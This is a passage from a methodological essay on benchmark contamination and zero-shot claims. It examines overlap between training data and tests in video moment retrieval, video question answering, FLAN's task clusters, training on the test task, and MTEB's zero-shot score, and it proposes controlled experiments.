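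LongVLM and Video-ChatGPT were trained on the same pairs, so LongVLM's 12.4-point advantage cannot come from more exposure to ActivityNet. Both groups also started from the same kind of image model and trained only the layer that passes visual features to the language model. LongVLM differs mainly in how it condenses a video. Models can also do well on this test without video training. In *MM1.5*, Zhang and colleagues reported 52.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on images and text but not on video.

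Weng and colleagues list results for another video model, BT-Adapter, before and after it was trained on additional data. The benchmark, which Maaz and colleagues made from 500 ActivityNet videos, uses a language model to grade answers out of 5. BT-Adapter averaged 2.37 after training on 10 million examples, and 2.69 after its developers added 100,000 more, apparently the Video-ChatGPT pairs. The additional data came from the same collection as the test, but it also gave the model practice at following instructions and writing detailed answers, so the gain of 0.32 combines all of these effects.

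### The marks in the iMOVE comparison

ActivityNet Captions is a dataset of ActivityNet videos in which each event has a sentence and a start and end time. Researchers use it for two tasks. In *moment retrieval*, a model receives a sentence and must find the matching interval. In *dense captioning*, it must find the events itself and describe them. The usual score for an interval is its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one:

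IoU = length of the overlap between the two intervals / total length they cover together.

If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model predicts seconds 15 to 25, the IoU is 5/15, or 0.33. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all sentences.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *iMOVE*, compared their model with others on these tasks and marked four of the others as not strictly zero-shot on ActivityNet Captions. They cited "potential data leakage" and gave a reason for each:

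- PiTe's developers had trained it on the Video-ChatGPT pairs.
- HawkEye's developers had used the Video-ChatGPT pairs and TextVR, a video retrieval dataset that includes ActivityNet videos.
- Grounded-VideoLLM's developers had used both of these and three more datasets built from ActivityNet: ANet-RTL, VCG-Plus-112K and VideoChat2-Conv.
- VTimeLLM's developers had trained it on ActivityNet Captions itself.

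If VTimeLLM's developers used the training split, as is usual, its score is in-domain. The other three models trained on videos from the same collection as the test videos, mostly with different labels. Li and colleagues named datasets but not splits, so their reasons do not show that any of the four models trained on test videos.

The table lists the models with a reported mIoU on ActivityNet Captions, except the base model that Li and colleagues used for iMOVE. SODA_c is a dense-captioning score that rewards a coherent account of the whole video. Charades-STA is a moment-retrieval benchmark made from Charades. A dash means no score was available.

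| Model | Marked | mIoU, ActivityNet Captions | SODA_c, ActivityNet Captions | mIoU, Charades-STA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded-VideoLLM | yes | 36.1 | 6.0 | 36.8 |
| HawkEye | yes | 32.7 | – | 33.7 |
| VTimeLLM | yes | 30.4 | 5.8 | 31.2 |
| iMOVE | no | 29.7 | 3.4 | 47.3 |
| Momentor | no | 29.3 | 2.3 | 28.5 |
| PiTe | yes | 22.0 | 5.1 | – |
| VideoChat | no | 17.4 | 0.9 | 25.9 |
| Video-ChatGPT | no | 14.2 | 1.9 | 19.7 |

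PiTe is marked because of Video-ChatGPT's training pairs, but Video-ChatGPT itself is not. By the standard that Li and colleagues applied to the other models, it should be marked too. Its mIoU is the lowest in the table, so marking it would weaken any impression that exposure to ActivityNet is associated with high scores.

The four marked models do not have consistently higher mIoU scores than the others. They average 30.3, close to iMOVE's 29.7 and Momentor's 29.3. This does not show that overlap has no effect, because the models differ in too many other ways. Video-ChatGPT, for example, was trained to describe videos and answer questions about them, but not to give start and end times. Even VTimeLLM, which was trained on the benchmark's own dataset, scored only 0.7 points above iMOVE, so this comparison is too crude to show the effect of a shared source.

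Other experiments by Li and colleagues show that changes unrelated to ActivityNet can move a model's mIoU on ActivityNet Captions by several points. They trained iMOVE on progressively larger mixtures, none of which included the ActivityNet datasets they had excluded, and its score rose from 20.3 with the smallest mixture to 29.7 with the full one. In a separate test, adding a marker of the time after each video frame raised the score from 26.3 to 29.2.

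Charades-STA offers a partial control because the marks do not apply to it. iMOVE beat Grounded-VideoLLM by 10.5 points on Charades-STA but trailed it by 6.4 on ActivityNet Captions. Exposure to ActivityNet could produce such a reversal, but Momentor, which has no mark, did about equally well on both benchmarks, as did three of the marked models. Video-ChatGPT did worse on ActivityNet than on Charades-STA despite training on ActivityNet videos. The reversal may have more to do with iMOVE's unusually high score on Charades-STA, which rose from 25.4 to 44.8 when Li and colleagues added datasets for finding a moment from a sentence.

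The captioning scores follow the marks more closely. The three marked models with a SODA_c score reached 5.1 to 6.0, and no unmarked model exceeded 3.4. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned iMOVE on the benchmark, it scored 6.0, the same as Grounded-VideoLLM's supposedly zero-shot result. PiTe scored much lower than Momentor at finding events (22.0 against 29.3) but more than twice as high on SODA_c. PiTe's training included expanded ActivityNet captions, so it may have learned what such captions usually contain. However, scores on METEOR, which compares the wording of captions, do not divide the same way. iMOVE, VTimeLLM and Grounded-VideoLLM all scored 6.8.

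### Closer comparisons and a controlled test

Comparing one model before and after training is more informative. For *OmniVTG*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026) gathered 46,176 videos from YouTube and Bilibili and had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro describe their events with start and end times. They set aside 10,871 randomly chosen videos for a test and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an existing model, on the rest. The share of the model's answers with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 34.5% to 62.3% on the new test and from 13.6% to 25.6% on ActivityNet Captions. In percentage points, the gain was more than twice as large on the new test, whose videos came from the same collection as the training videos.

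Part of that difference probably comes from the labels. Gemini generated the first version of the test labels as well, and human annotators then corrected them. About 94% of Gemini's intervals had an IoU above 0.5 with the corrected ones, so a model that had learned to label videos as Gemini does would do well on the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their test might favour their model, so they also tested it on sentences with rare words from ActivityNet Captions.

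In *MM1.5*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the video version of their model on a mixture that included data from LLaVA-Hound, whose videos came from ActivityNet, VIDAL and WebVid. They labelled tests from those three collections "in-domain" and tests from four others "out-of-domain". For the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 16.2 points on the first group and 12.2 on the second. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to unfamiliar sources. The gain on WebVid (13.0 points) was smaller than the gains on two out-of-domain tests. The mixture also contained questions from ActivityNet-QA itself, but the average in-domain gain is about the same without that test.

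None of these experiments isolates the source. A controlled test would hold fixed the starting model, the number of training examples, the way researchers made the labels and the training procedure. Only the choice of videos would vary. To measure same-video overlap, researchers could divide the test videos at random into halves A and B and write the same kind of captions for both, without timestamps. They would train one copy of the model on the captions for A and another on those for B, then test both copies on both halves. If s_AB is the score of the copy trained on A and tested on B, the effect of having seen a video is

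½ [(s_AA − s_AB) + (s_BB − s_BA)].

Any difference in difficulty between the halves cancels out, because each half is used once as the seen videos and once as the unseen ones. To measure same-collection overlap, researchers could train a third copy on other ActivityNet videos and a fourth on videos of similar length and content from other sources. The difference between those two copies' scores on the ActivityNet test would estimate how much training on the same collection raises the score.

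### Seeing a video without its timestamps

Developers could defend the zero-shot label by arguing that a model does not learn when an event happens from a video without timestamps. For moment retrieval, this argument is partly convincing. The published examples of Video-ChatGPT captions give events in order but not their times in seconds. HawkEye had trained on these captions and their videos, yet fine-tuning on ActivityNet data still raised its mIoU by 6.4 points, from 32.7 to 39.1. Exposure to the videos had evidently not taught it everything that direct training could. Also, only a single linear layer changed during training in Video-ChatGPT and LongVLM, which leaves little room to store facts about individual videos.

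Remembering the order of events could also help a model locate them. Suppose a video shows three events of about equal length. A model that remembers a sentence as the description of the second event could answer with the middle third of the video and be nearly right without analysing the footage. This would work only if the model had trained on the same video, which nobody has shown for these models, and had enough capacity to remember the captions.

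The defence does not cover every marked model either. Grounded-VideoLLM, which had the highest mIoU in the comparison, used ANet-RTL, a dataset that teaches a model to reason about when something happens and includes time intervals in its answers. VTimeLLM's training data also contained timestamps, which came from ActivityNet Captions.

For question answering, the argument is weaker still, because the answers rarely depend on timestamps. *LLaVA-Video* noted that a single frame is enough to answer many ActivityNet-QA questions, such as one about the colour of a ball. One Video-ChatGPT training example describes a man playing the bagpipes to people on a couch, and its questions and answers mention his black shirt and the number of listeners. If that video were also in the test, the training data could contain the answer to a test question even though nobody had copied the question.

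The strength of the defence therefore depends on the training labels and the test task. A training caption without timestamps reveals less about the test answers in moment retrieval than in question answering or captioning.

### Excluding, marking and ignoring shared sources

Li and colleagues excluded STAR from iMOVE's training data because it is linked to Charades, and also excluded five datasets linked to ActivityNet. They used only the parts of LLaVA-Video-178K that did not come from Charades, ActivityNet or Ego4D. This is much stricter than excluding only the benchmark itself. However, they did not flag any other model's results on Charades-STA, although training on STAR could create the same problem there.

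iMOVE's exclusions also have gaps. It excluded data by the name of the dataset or collection, and its training videos included material from InternVid-10M and YT-Temporal-1B. Those collections and ActivityNet all take videos from YouTube, so they could share some, which only a comparison of video identifiers would reveal. iMOVE also kept HACS, which uses ActivityNet's list of 200 action classes, so the model had trained on the same label scheme. Finally, it started from an existing model, InternVL2-4B, and did not discuss that model's earlier training data, so the exclusions apply only to the final stage of training.

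Other researchers mark only the benchmarks whose training splits they used. *LLaVA-Video* labels every score in its main results table zero-shot but adds an asterisk if the benchmark's training set was in the training data. ActivityNet-QA has an asterisk. The benchmark that Maaz and colleagues built from ActivityNet videos does not, and neither does EgoSchema, although its source, Ego4D, was one of the ten collections behind the training data. The asterisk shows whether a model was trained on questions from the benchmark's training set, but not whether it was trained on the benchmark's videos or others from the same collection.

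The marks in *iMOVE* have not become standard practice. A year later, Zheng and colleagues included HawkEye and VTimeLLM in a zero-shot comparison on ActivityNet without marking them. They were stricter with UniTime, leaving out its score on the sentences with rare words because the only released version had been fine-tuned on ActivityNet Captions. VTimeLLM had also trained on that dataset, according to Li and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues describe no check for ActivityNet videos among those they collected from YouTube. They searched for videos that matched words missing from older datasets, which probably makes overlap less likely but does not rule it out.

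Overlap can also come from a component that someone else trained. The comparison in *OmniVTG* includes ChatVTG, which located 22.5% of the ActivityNet events with an IoU of at least 0.5. According to Wu and colleagues, ChatVTG uses Video-ChatGPT to caption parts of a video, then looks for the caption closest to the query. Even if ChatVTG's developers did no training of their own, Video-ChatGPT had already been trained on ActivityNet.

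## Shared annotation styles and task formats

Even after developers remove every class, text and video that the training mixture shares with a test, a model may still have learned the test's annotation style and task format. Annotation style includes choices such as how much of the lead-up annotators count as part of an event. Task format is the form of the questions and answers, such as four lettered options or a start and end time in seconds.

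### The value of knowing a boundary rule

Suppose a video shows a woman lifting a barbell. One group of annotators counts the lift from the moment the bar leaves the floor until it lands, from second 10 to second 20. Another group includes her grip beforehand and her step back afterwards, from second 8 to second 22. Both rules are sensible. Two models that locate the lift equally well but have learned different rules get these IoU scores:

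| | Test labels: 10 to 20 | Test labels: 8 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that learned the narrow rule | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/14 = 0.71 |
| Model that learned the wide rule | 10/14 = 0.71 | 14/14 = 1.00 |

Neither model needs to have seen this video, or any barbell, to have learned its rule. If an event lasts L seconds and the wide rule adds p seconds at each end, a mismatch gives

IoU = L / (L + 2p).

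With p = 2, a 60-second event scores 0.94, but a 4-second event scores 0.50. Researchers often report the share of answers with an IoU of at least 0.7, and the mismatch alone would put every event shorter than about 9.3 seconds below that threshold.

A model that has learned the test's annotation rule can also outscore one that locates events more accurately. On the wide labels, a model that learned the wide rule but answers a second late, 9 to 23, scores 13/15 (0.87), while a model that locates the lift exactly but applies the narrow rule scores 0.71.

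Format can matter just as much, because a scoring program may give zero to a correct time written in a form it cannot read. There is also evidence that answering in a particular format is partly a separate skill. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when, during training, a language model became able to retrieve facts in different formats. The model became competent at completing sentences and filling in blanks after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took 868,000 steps, and verifying statements took longer still.

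### FLAN's task clusters

FLAN's rule for unseen tasks addresses part of this problem by excluding every dataset of the tested type from instruction tuning. To apply it, Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters and trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. To test natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they removed every inference dataset. They also removed the paraphrase cluster, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is too similar a task. They made a comparable exception for reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning, because one cluster mixes the two.

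These exclusions remove other datasets that teach the same task with similar questions and labels, but which datasets remain depends on how the researchers drew the clusters. They put OpenBookQA under reading comprehension and ARC under closed-book question answering, although both consist of school-level multiple-choice science questions. Under the exclusions they describe, OpenBookQA stayed in the training data when they tested ARC.

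The task clusters also shared an answer format. For every classification task, Wei and colleagues listed the permitted answers in the prompt. A model tested on natural language inference had therefore already been trained to choose from such a list on other tasks. GPT-3's developers had instead compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, so some of FLAN's advantage over GPT-3 could come from the format.

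Two experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the form of a request matters. When they fine-tuned on the same tasks without written instructions, the model did substantially worse on unseen task clusters. FLAN also beat its untuned base model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks, many of which involve finishing a sentence. They explained that instructions are largely redundant when a test resembles the original language-modelling task. That fits the idea that FLAN had partly learned how to respond to requests.

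"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" reports that average performance on three unseen task clusters generally rose as the number of training clusters increased from one to seven. The paper notes that this experiment could not show which training cluster helped which test. The improvement could come from following instructions better, practising the answer format or learning related skills from other clusters.

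### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines what happens when developers prepare models for a type of test without using its questions. Some developers now include instructions or question templates in pretraining. Others, including those of Llama 3, chose their data mixture partly by how it affected benchmark scores, which can make the mixture suit a benchmark even if it contains nothing from it.

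The researchers compared 56 *base models*, which have been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. To separate the effect of newer training practices from that of more computing power, they fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

Here A is accuracy, C is the compute used for pretraining, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c_e is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing. α is the rate of improvement beyond that point, and ε is random noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

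They then trained every model on the same task-specific examples. For MMLU, these were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them almost disappeared.

| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal practice |
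|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | not reported |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | not reported |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | not reported |

In a *cloze* test, researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its choice. The model never sees the options side by side. None of the gaps was statistically significant, either on cloze tests or after equal practice.

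The extra training also changed how model families ranked. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was better than Llama 2 and Pythia at any given amount of compute, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute at about the same rate, and none was clearly better. The apparent gain since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

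The cloze results also explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish training on the test task from contamination. A model that had memorized ARC's questions and answers should have an advantage in either format, but the newer models led only when the researchers listed the options. This suggests that the models had become better at multiple choice rather than simply remembering the items. The researchers consider training on test data a violation of benchmark rules, but training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

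The evidence about format is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. The gap on MMLU disappears when the prompt changes, even without further training. On GSM8K, it disappears only after the models are trained on hundreds of thousands of maths examples, which could teach mathematics as well as answer format. The GSM8K result supports preparing models equally before comparing them, but it cannot separate the effect of format from that of skill.

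### Equal practice without a training set

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, accepted the argument for giving models equal practice but questioned how to do it. Many benchmarks have no training set, and results can depend heavily on the data used instead. When they fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from different sources, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They also objected that MMLU's accompanying training data is largely reading comprehension, while the test measures knowledge.

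That mismatch is a drawback for a general method, but it strengthens the original argument about format. Reading-comprehension questions provide few of the facts that MMLU requires, yet training on them closed the gap between older and newer models.

Wang and Heckel's alternative first trains the model by reinforcement learning on a single labelled example, which teaches it the expected answer format. The model then answers the test questions repeatedly without seeing the correct answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches its most common answer to that question. The choice of labelled example changed MATH500 accuracy by less than one point. The method made model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark, more consistent with each other.

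Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained further for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the difference nearly vanished after the adjustment was applied to both. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead. On a benchmark of clinical diagnosis, base models started with low scores but reached accuracy comparable to doctors'.

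Wang and Heckel concluded that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. But rewarding a model on maths questions could improve its reasoning as well as its use of the format, which would also explain their results. They found almost the same accuracy on questions kept out of the adjustment, which makes memorization unlikely but does not show that the adjustment taught only the format. The adjusted scores are also not zero-shot with respect to the test questions, because the models usually trained on those questions, though without their answers.

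### LLaVA-Video's question types

Developers can also carry a benchmark's format into training when they generate new data. For LLaVA-Video, Zhang and colleagues defined 16 types of question with reference to four public benchmarks: NExT-QA, ActivityNet-QA, TempCompass and a suite of tests for complex reasoning about video. The types include questions about causes, counting, speed, camera direction, actions that never happen in the scene, and the order of events.

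For each type, GPT-4o received a definition and three sample video descriptions, each with a question and answer. It then wrote at most one question-answer pair of that type for each new video. Training on this data could expose the model to the kinds of question found in the four benchmarks without including any of their questions.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of adding the new data to LLaVA-Hound, an earlier training set. Accuracy on NExT-QA rose from 64.4% to 80.1%, according to their table, although their text gives the increase as 31.9 points. The table shows smaller gains on VideoMME (9.1 points), PerceptionTest (5.7) and EgoSchema (5.5). They then added the training sets of NExT-QA, ActivityNet-QA and PerceptionTest, which raised accuracy on PerceptionTest by another 11.9 points but left NExT-QA unchanged. Training on the generated questions may already have provided most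 of the benefit of training on NExT-QA's own questions.

Besides the question types, the answer format and the source of the videos could also explain the results. All four tests are multiple choice, and the new data has 196,000 multiple-choice questions, while LLaVA-Hound has none. NExT-QA's videos come from VidOR, which is also one of the sources of the new data. To isolate the effect of the question types, researchers could generate two sets of questions about the same videos in the same answer format, with only one set using the benchmarks' question types.

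The LLaVA-Video results table marks two of the four benchmarks, NExT-QA and ActivityNet-QA, with asterisks and leaves out the other two. A problem would arise if someone trained a new model on the generated data and reported a zero-shot score on TempCompass. The model would not have seen that benchmark's questions, but it would have trained on question types partly modelled on them.

### TimeLens and its two sets of labels

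*TimeLens* (2025), a study of moment retrieval, which it calls video temporal grounding, re-annotated the benchmarks Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights. Each description had to be clear, match an event in the video, differ from the video's other descriptions and not reveal when the event occurs, as "ending credits" does. Each interval had to have precise boundaries and include every moment that fits the description.

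By these criteria, 34.9% of Charades-STA samples had inaccurate annotations and 20.6% repeated another description of the same video. Human annotators corrected the errors without seeing the original times, and a second annotator checked each sample. They rewrote 6,463 of the 9,404 descriptions in the final set and revised only the times for the other 2,941. The new benchmark therefore uses the old videos with mostly new or reworded descriptions.

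To create the training set TimeLens-100K, the researchers used multimodal models to write new labels for videos from existing training sets. They stated that they had developed this process "entirely independently" of the manual work on the benchmarks, and the labelling methods did differ. But the researchers had judged the old training labels by the same criteria as the benchmark labels, and replaced them because so many fell short. The new training and benchmark labels could therefore share a standard, including a preference for tight boundaries, even if none were copied.

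Training on TimeLens-100K in place of the original labels raised mIoU by 12 to 13 points on each re-annotated benchmark. The researchers took this as direct evidence of better training data, but a shared annotation style could produce a similar result. Scores on the original benchmark labels help separate the two explanations. The table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with TimeLens-7B, which the researchers built from it.

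| Benchmark | mIoU with new labels | mIoU with original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA | 39.3 to 48.8 (+9.5) | 43.6 to 42.3 (−1.3) |
| ActivityNet Captions | 31.4 to 46.2 (+14.8) | 26.4 to 37.7 (+11.3) |
| QVHighlights | 31.6 to 56.0 (+24.4) | 27.4 to 57.4 (+30.0) |

On ActivityNet Captions and QVHighlights, most or all of the gain also appears with the original labels, so a match between the new training and test labels cannot be the main cause.

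On Charades-STA with its original labels, by contrast, the share of answers with an IoU above 0.3 rose from 59.4% to 70.7%, but the share above 0.7 fell from 18.1% to 14.5%. TimeLens-7B found roughly the right moment more often but closely matched the old boundaries less often. Either a change of boundary rule or the correction of old mistakes would produce this pattern, and both probably contributed, given how many errors the annotators found.

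The new labels also changed the ranking of other models. Time-R1-7B led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 58.1 to 34.6 on the original Charades-STA labels but trailed it by 36.6 to 52.8 on the new ones. *TimeLens* attributes such reversals to poor labels in the old benchmarks. Models that had learned the old annotation habits would also lose ground when those habits changed.

### TimeLens2's training labels

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TimeLens2*, used TimeLens-8B, a later model from the same project, to help label a new training set. They then tested their models on the three re-annotated benchmarks and four others. Their labelling process had six steps:

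1. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote captions for long YouTube videos, both as a whole and for each segment.
2. Kimi-K2.5 turned the captions into descriptions of events and selected the segments that might contain them.
3. Two models, Qwen3-VL-30B and TimeLens-8B, separately marked the times of each event within those segments.
4. The researchers kept an event only if the two models' intervals had an IoU above 0.9, and used Qwen's times as the label.
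5. A further model checked that the video clip matched the description.
6. Qwen3-VL-235B adjusted each boundary after examining the three seconds on either side.

This left 93,232 labelled events from 23,793 videos. TimeLens-8B influenced which events were kept, although it did not supply their times. The filter favours events on which TimeLens-8B and Qwen place the boundaries almost identically. In the barbell example, the two boundary rules have an IoU of only 0.71, and a disagreement of that size would remove the event. Zhu and colleagues also searched for shared videos, but such a search cannot detect this influence.

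If the new training labels had taken on the style of the three re-annotated benchmarks, changes to those labels should help more on these benchmarks than on others. The averages below, calculated from Zhu and colleagues' results, show the change in mIoU for the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Change in training | Three re-annotated benchmarks | Four other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Using TimeLens-8B's unfiltered labels instead of Qwen's | +0.8 | −0.5 |
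| Refining the boundaries (step 6) | +3.8 | +0.1 |
| Adding TimeLens-100K to the new training set | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Training on TimeLens-100K alone, compared with no further training | +1.2 | +7.4 |

The first three changes helped more on the re-annotated benchmarks, as we would expect if the training labels shared their style. But the effect of using TimeLens-8B's labels is small, and that set was also larger. The difference is much clearer for boundary refinement. Refinement may have brought the training labels closer to the benchmarks' rule, but more precise training labels would also help more on tests with precise labels. Qwen made the adjustments, so TimeLens-8B was not the direct cause.

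The last row shows the opposite pattern. TimeLens-100K comes from the same team that re-annotated the three benchmarks, yet training on it helped far more on the four benchmarks that team had not re-annotated. The starting model had more room to improve on those four, but a gain of 7.4 points is hard to attribute to learning the re-annotated benchmarks' style. Overall, the results show signs of a shared boundary rule, but it explains only a small part of what these models learned.

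### The two-by-two test of format

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether varied wording and answer formats in training improve a model, keeping the training events, starting model and training method fixed. Requests used either a single wording or 27 different ones, such as questions and commands. Answers used either a single format or 28 different ones, including full sentences, labelled fields and bare intervals. The table gives average mIoU across the seven benchmarks.

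| | One answer format | 28 answer formats |
|---|---|---|
| One request wording | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| 27 request wordings | 45.0 | 45.8 |

Varying both the wording and the answer format raised the average by 0.9 points, more than the sum of the separate gains (0.5 and 0.1). Almost half of the improvement came from one benchmark, VUE-TR, which rose by 3.0 points. The researchers argued that variety helps a model separate the task of locating an event from the form of the answer. The results give this some support, but the effect is small. Before training, the same model averaged 34.7, so training with a single wording and answer format had already added 10.2 points.

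The experiment measures the benefit of variety, not the benefit of knowing the test's format in advance. To measure the latter, researchers would have to train one model with times in seconds and another with times in minutes and seconds, then test both models in both formats. The drop in score when the training and test formats differ would show how much the score depends on familiarity with the format.

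### When preparation undermines the claim

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. Organizers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and it became normal. By analogy, the researchers recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them.

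The analogy works well for comparing models that developers will adapt before use anyway, but it does not justify a zero-shot label. A runner who has trained at altitude may deserve to win a race there, but the win is little evidence of how well that runner would have done without the preparation.

Whether learning a format is legitimate therefore depends on what the score is supposed to show. MMLU is meant to test knowledge, so practice with lettered options removes an obstacle that has little to do with the subject being tested. Comparing models that had different amounts of this practice is still misleading. The FLAN paper claims that its model can perform new kinds of task from instructions. General practice at following instructions is the method it tests, but practice with a related task or the same list of answers makes the test task less new.

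A format's usefulness beyond the benchmark also matters. Anyone who searches a video needs times in a readable form, so learning to write them is ordinary preparation. Learning that one benchmark's annotators start an event two seconds early mainly helps on that benchmark and others with the same habit. Researchers can check whether a gain from related training data depends on the format or the annotation rule by asking the same questions in another format, or by scoring the same answers against labels that other people wrote under a different rule. If the gain disappears, it came at least partly from the format or the rule, and a claim of zero-shot ability should not rest on it.

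## Training on the benchmark's own training split

The most direct way for a model to learn a benchmark's sources, label scheme and question format is to train on the benchmark's own training split. The developers still keep the test items out of training, but the training mixture contains other items from the same dataset. If i gives the items and d the datasets in the training mixture T and the test set E, then

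i(T) ∩ i(E) = ∅ and d(T) ∩ d(E) ≠ ∅.

The model is zero-shot with respect to the test items but not with respect to the dataset, so its score is in-domain.

### Why in-domain scores need separate rankings

Benchmark makers publish training splits for researchers to train on. In ordinary supervised learning, researchers label a set of examples, hold some out and train a model on the rest. The score on the held-out examples estimates how well the model will do on new examples collected and labeled the same way. A company that sorts customer emails needs this estimate, because it can label a few thousand of last year's emails and expects next year's to be similar.

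A score obtained after training on the benchmark's training split can mislead someone choosing a model for material that nobody has labelled. Suppose model A scores 60% without training on the benchmark, and model B would score 55%. B's developers add the training split to its training data and report 67%. A reader with a different kind of video would choose B based on the reported scores, although A is probably the better model for them. The ranking could also mislead a reader who does have labelled data, because A might gain just as much from the same training.

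The size of the gain varies widely. Finetuning on ActivityNet-QA more than tripled the accuracy of the *Just Ask* model, while similar training on ActivityNet data helped HawkEye much less. In both cases, researchers finetuned an already trained model on the benchmark's training data. Developers now more often include several training splits in a large mixture, which makes the effect of each split harder to see.

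### LLaVA-Video before and after three training sets

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such an addition in *LLaVA-Video*. They took a model trained only on images and fine-tuned it separately on four mixtures, each larger than the last. The third mixture added the training sets of NExT-QA, ActivityNet-QA and PerceptionTest, a benchmark of fine-grained perception. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

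| Training data | NExT-QA | PerceptionTest | EgoSchema | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound | 64.4 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| Plus the generated LLaVA-Video-178K | 80.1 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 63.2 |
| Plus the three training sets | 80.1 | 69.0 | 55.6 | 61.9 |
| Plus image data | 83.2 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 63.4 |

Despite the large gain on PerceptionTest, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on EgoSchema and 1.3 points on Video-MME, neither of which had a training set in the mixture. If the new data had mainly improved the model's general understanding of video, those two scores should have risen too. The small falls may be due to chance, since Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error and the later addition of images moved every score by 1 to 3 points. The gain on PerceptionTest is far larger than any of these changes.

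It also took little data. The full mixture included about 19,600 multiple-choice questions from existing datasets, roughly 1.2% of its 1.65 million video examples.

Accuracy on NExT-QA did not change, perhaps because the model had already learned most of what the NExT-QA training set offers from the generated questions. The table has no column for ActivityNet-QA, so it does not show how that benchmark's training set affected accuracy on its own test set.

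In the paper's main results, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Video scores 67.9% on PerceptionTest, with an asterisk because it trained on the benchmark's training set. LLaVA-OneVision, an earlier model of the same size, scores 57.1% without an asterisk. In the ablation, LLaVA-Video also scored 57.1% before Zhang and colleagues added the three training sets, so its entire lead on this benchmark appeared when they added them. With those sets, it also passed the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, which scored 66.9%.

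On ActivityNet-QA, by contrast, LLaVA-Video scores 56.5% with an asterisk, while the smaller LLaVA-OneVision scores 56.6% without one. Readers can tell from an asterisk that two scores are not comparable, but not whether the advantage is 12 points or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also label these scores inconsistently. In the ablation they treat NExT-QA and PerceptionTest as in-domain and only EgoSchema and Video-MME as zero-shot, but in the main table they label all four zero-shot.

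### MTEB's zero-shot score

Leaderboards that rank many models on many datasets have the same problem on a larger scale. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) compares models that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Its tasks include classification, clustering and retrieval (finding the documents that best match a query), and businesses use its public leaderboard to choose models.

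Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, described how the benchmark's maintainers dealt with models trained on data much like the tests, particularly on training splits from the same sources. They asked contributors to declare which datasets they had used and then calculated a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − n_train / n_total.

The zero-shot score is the percentage of a benchmark's datasets that a model was not trained on. For example, e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the second English version of MTEB, so it was trained on about 5% of the benchmark's datasets. On a benchmark of 40 datasets, that would be two.

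Chung and colleagues took this model's strong results as a sign that it generalizes well to unseen tasks. The declared datasets alone give little reason to doubt this, because even a 20-point gain from training on each of two of the 40 datasets would raise the model's average by only one point.

They also plotted models' average results against their zero-shot scores on the older English version, and concluded that the highest-ranked models score well because they were trained on benchmark tasks. This plot is weaker evidence than LLaVA-Video's before-and-after comparison, because developers with more money and experience may both build better models and train them on more datasets. That would produce the same pattern even if the benchmark's training splits added little.

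The formula also ignores how a dataset was used in training. MTEB's form for describing a model can record which split was used, and its example entry is the test split of ArguAna, a retrieval dataset of arguments. Training on a test split is a much more serious problem than training on a training split, but either one adds 1 to n_train.

### The dispute over the leaderboard filter

At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a score of 100% and models whose training data were unknown. According to Chung and colleagues, users objected that this penalized transparency. A model would disappear from the list if its developer declared one training split out of 40, but would stay if the developer declared nothing, even if it had been trained on all 40.

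The maintainers accepted the objection and replaced the filter with what they call a more granular approach, which gives users the information without hiding the models. *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, from the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that users of a later, rebuilt version of the leaderboard can see whether a model trained on benchmark data.

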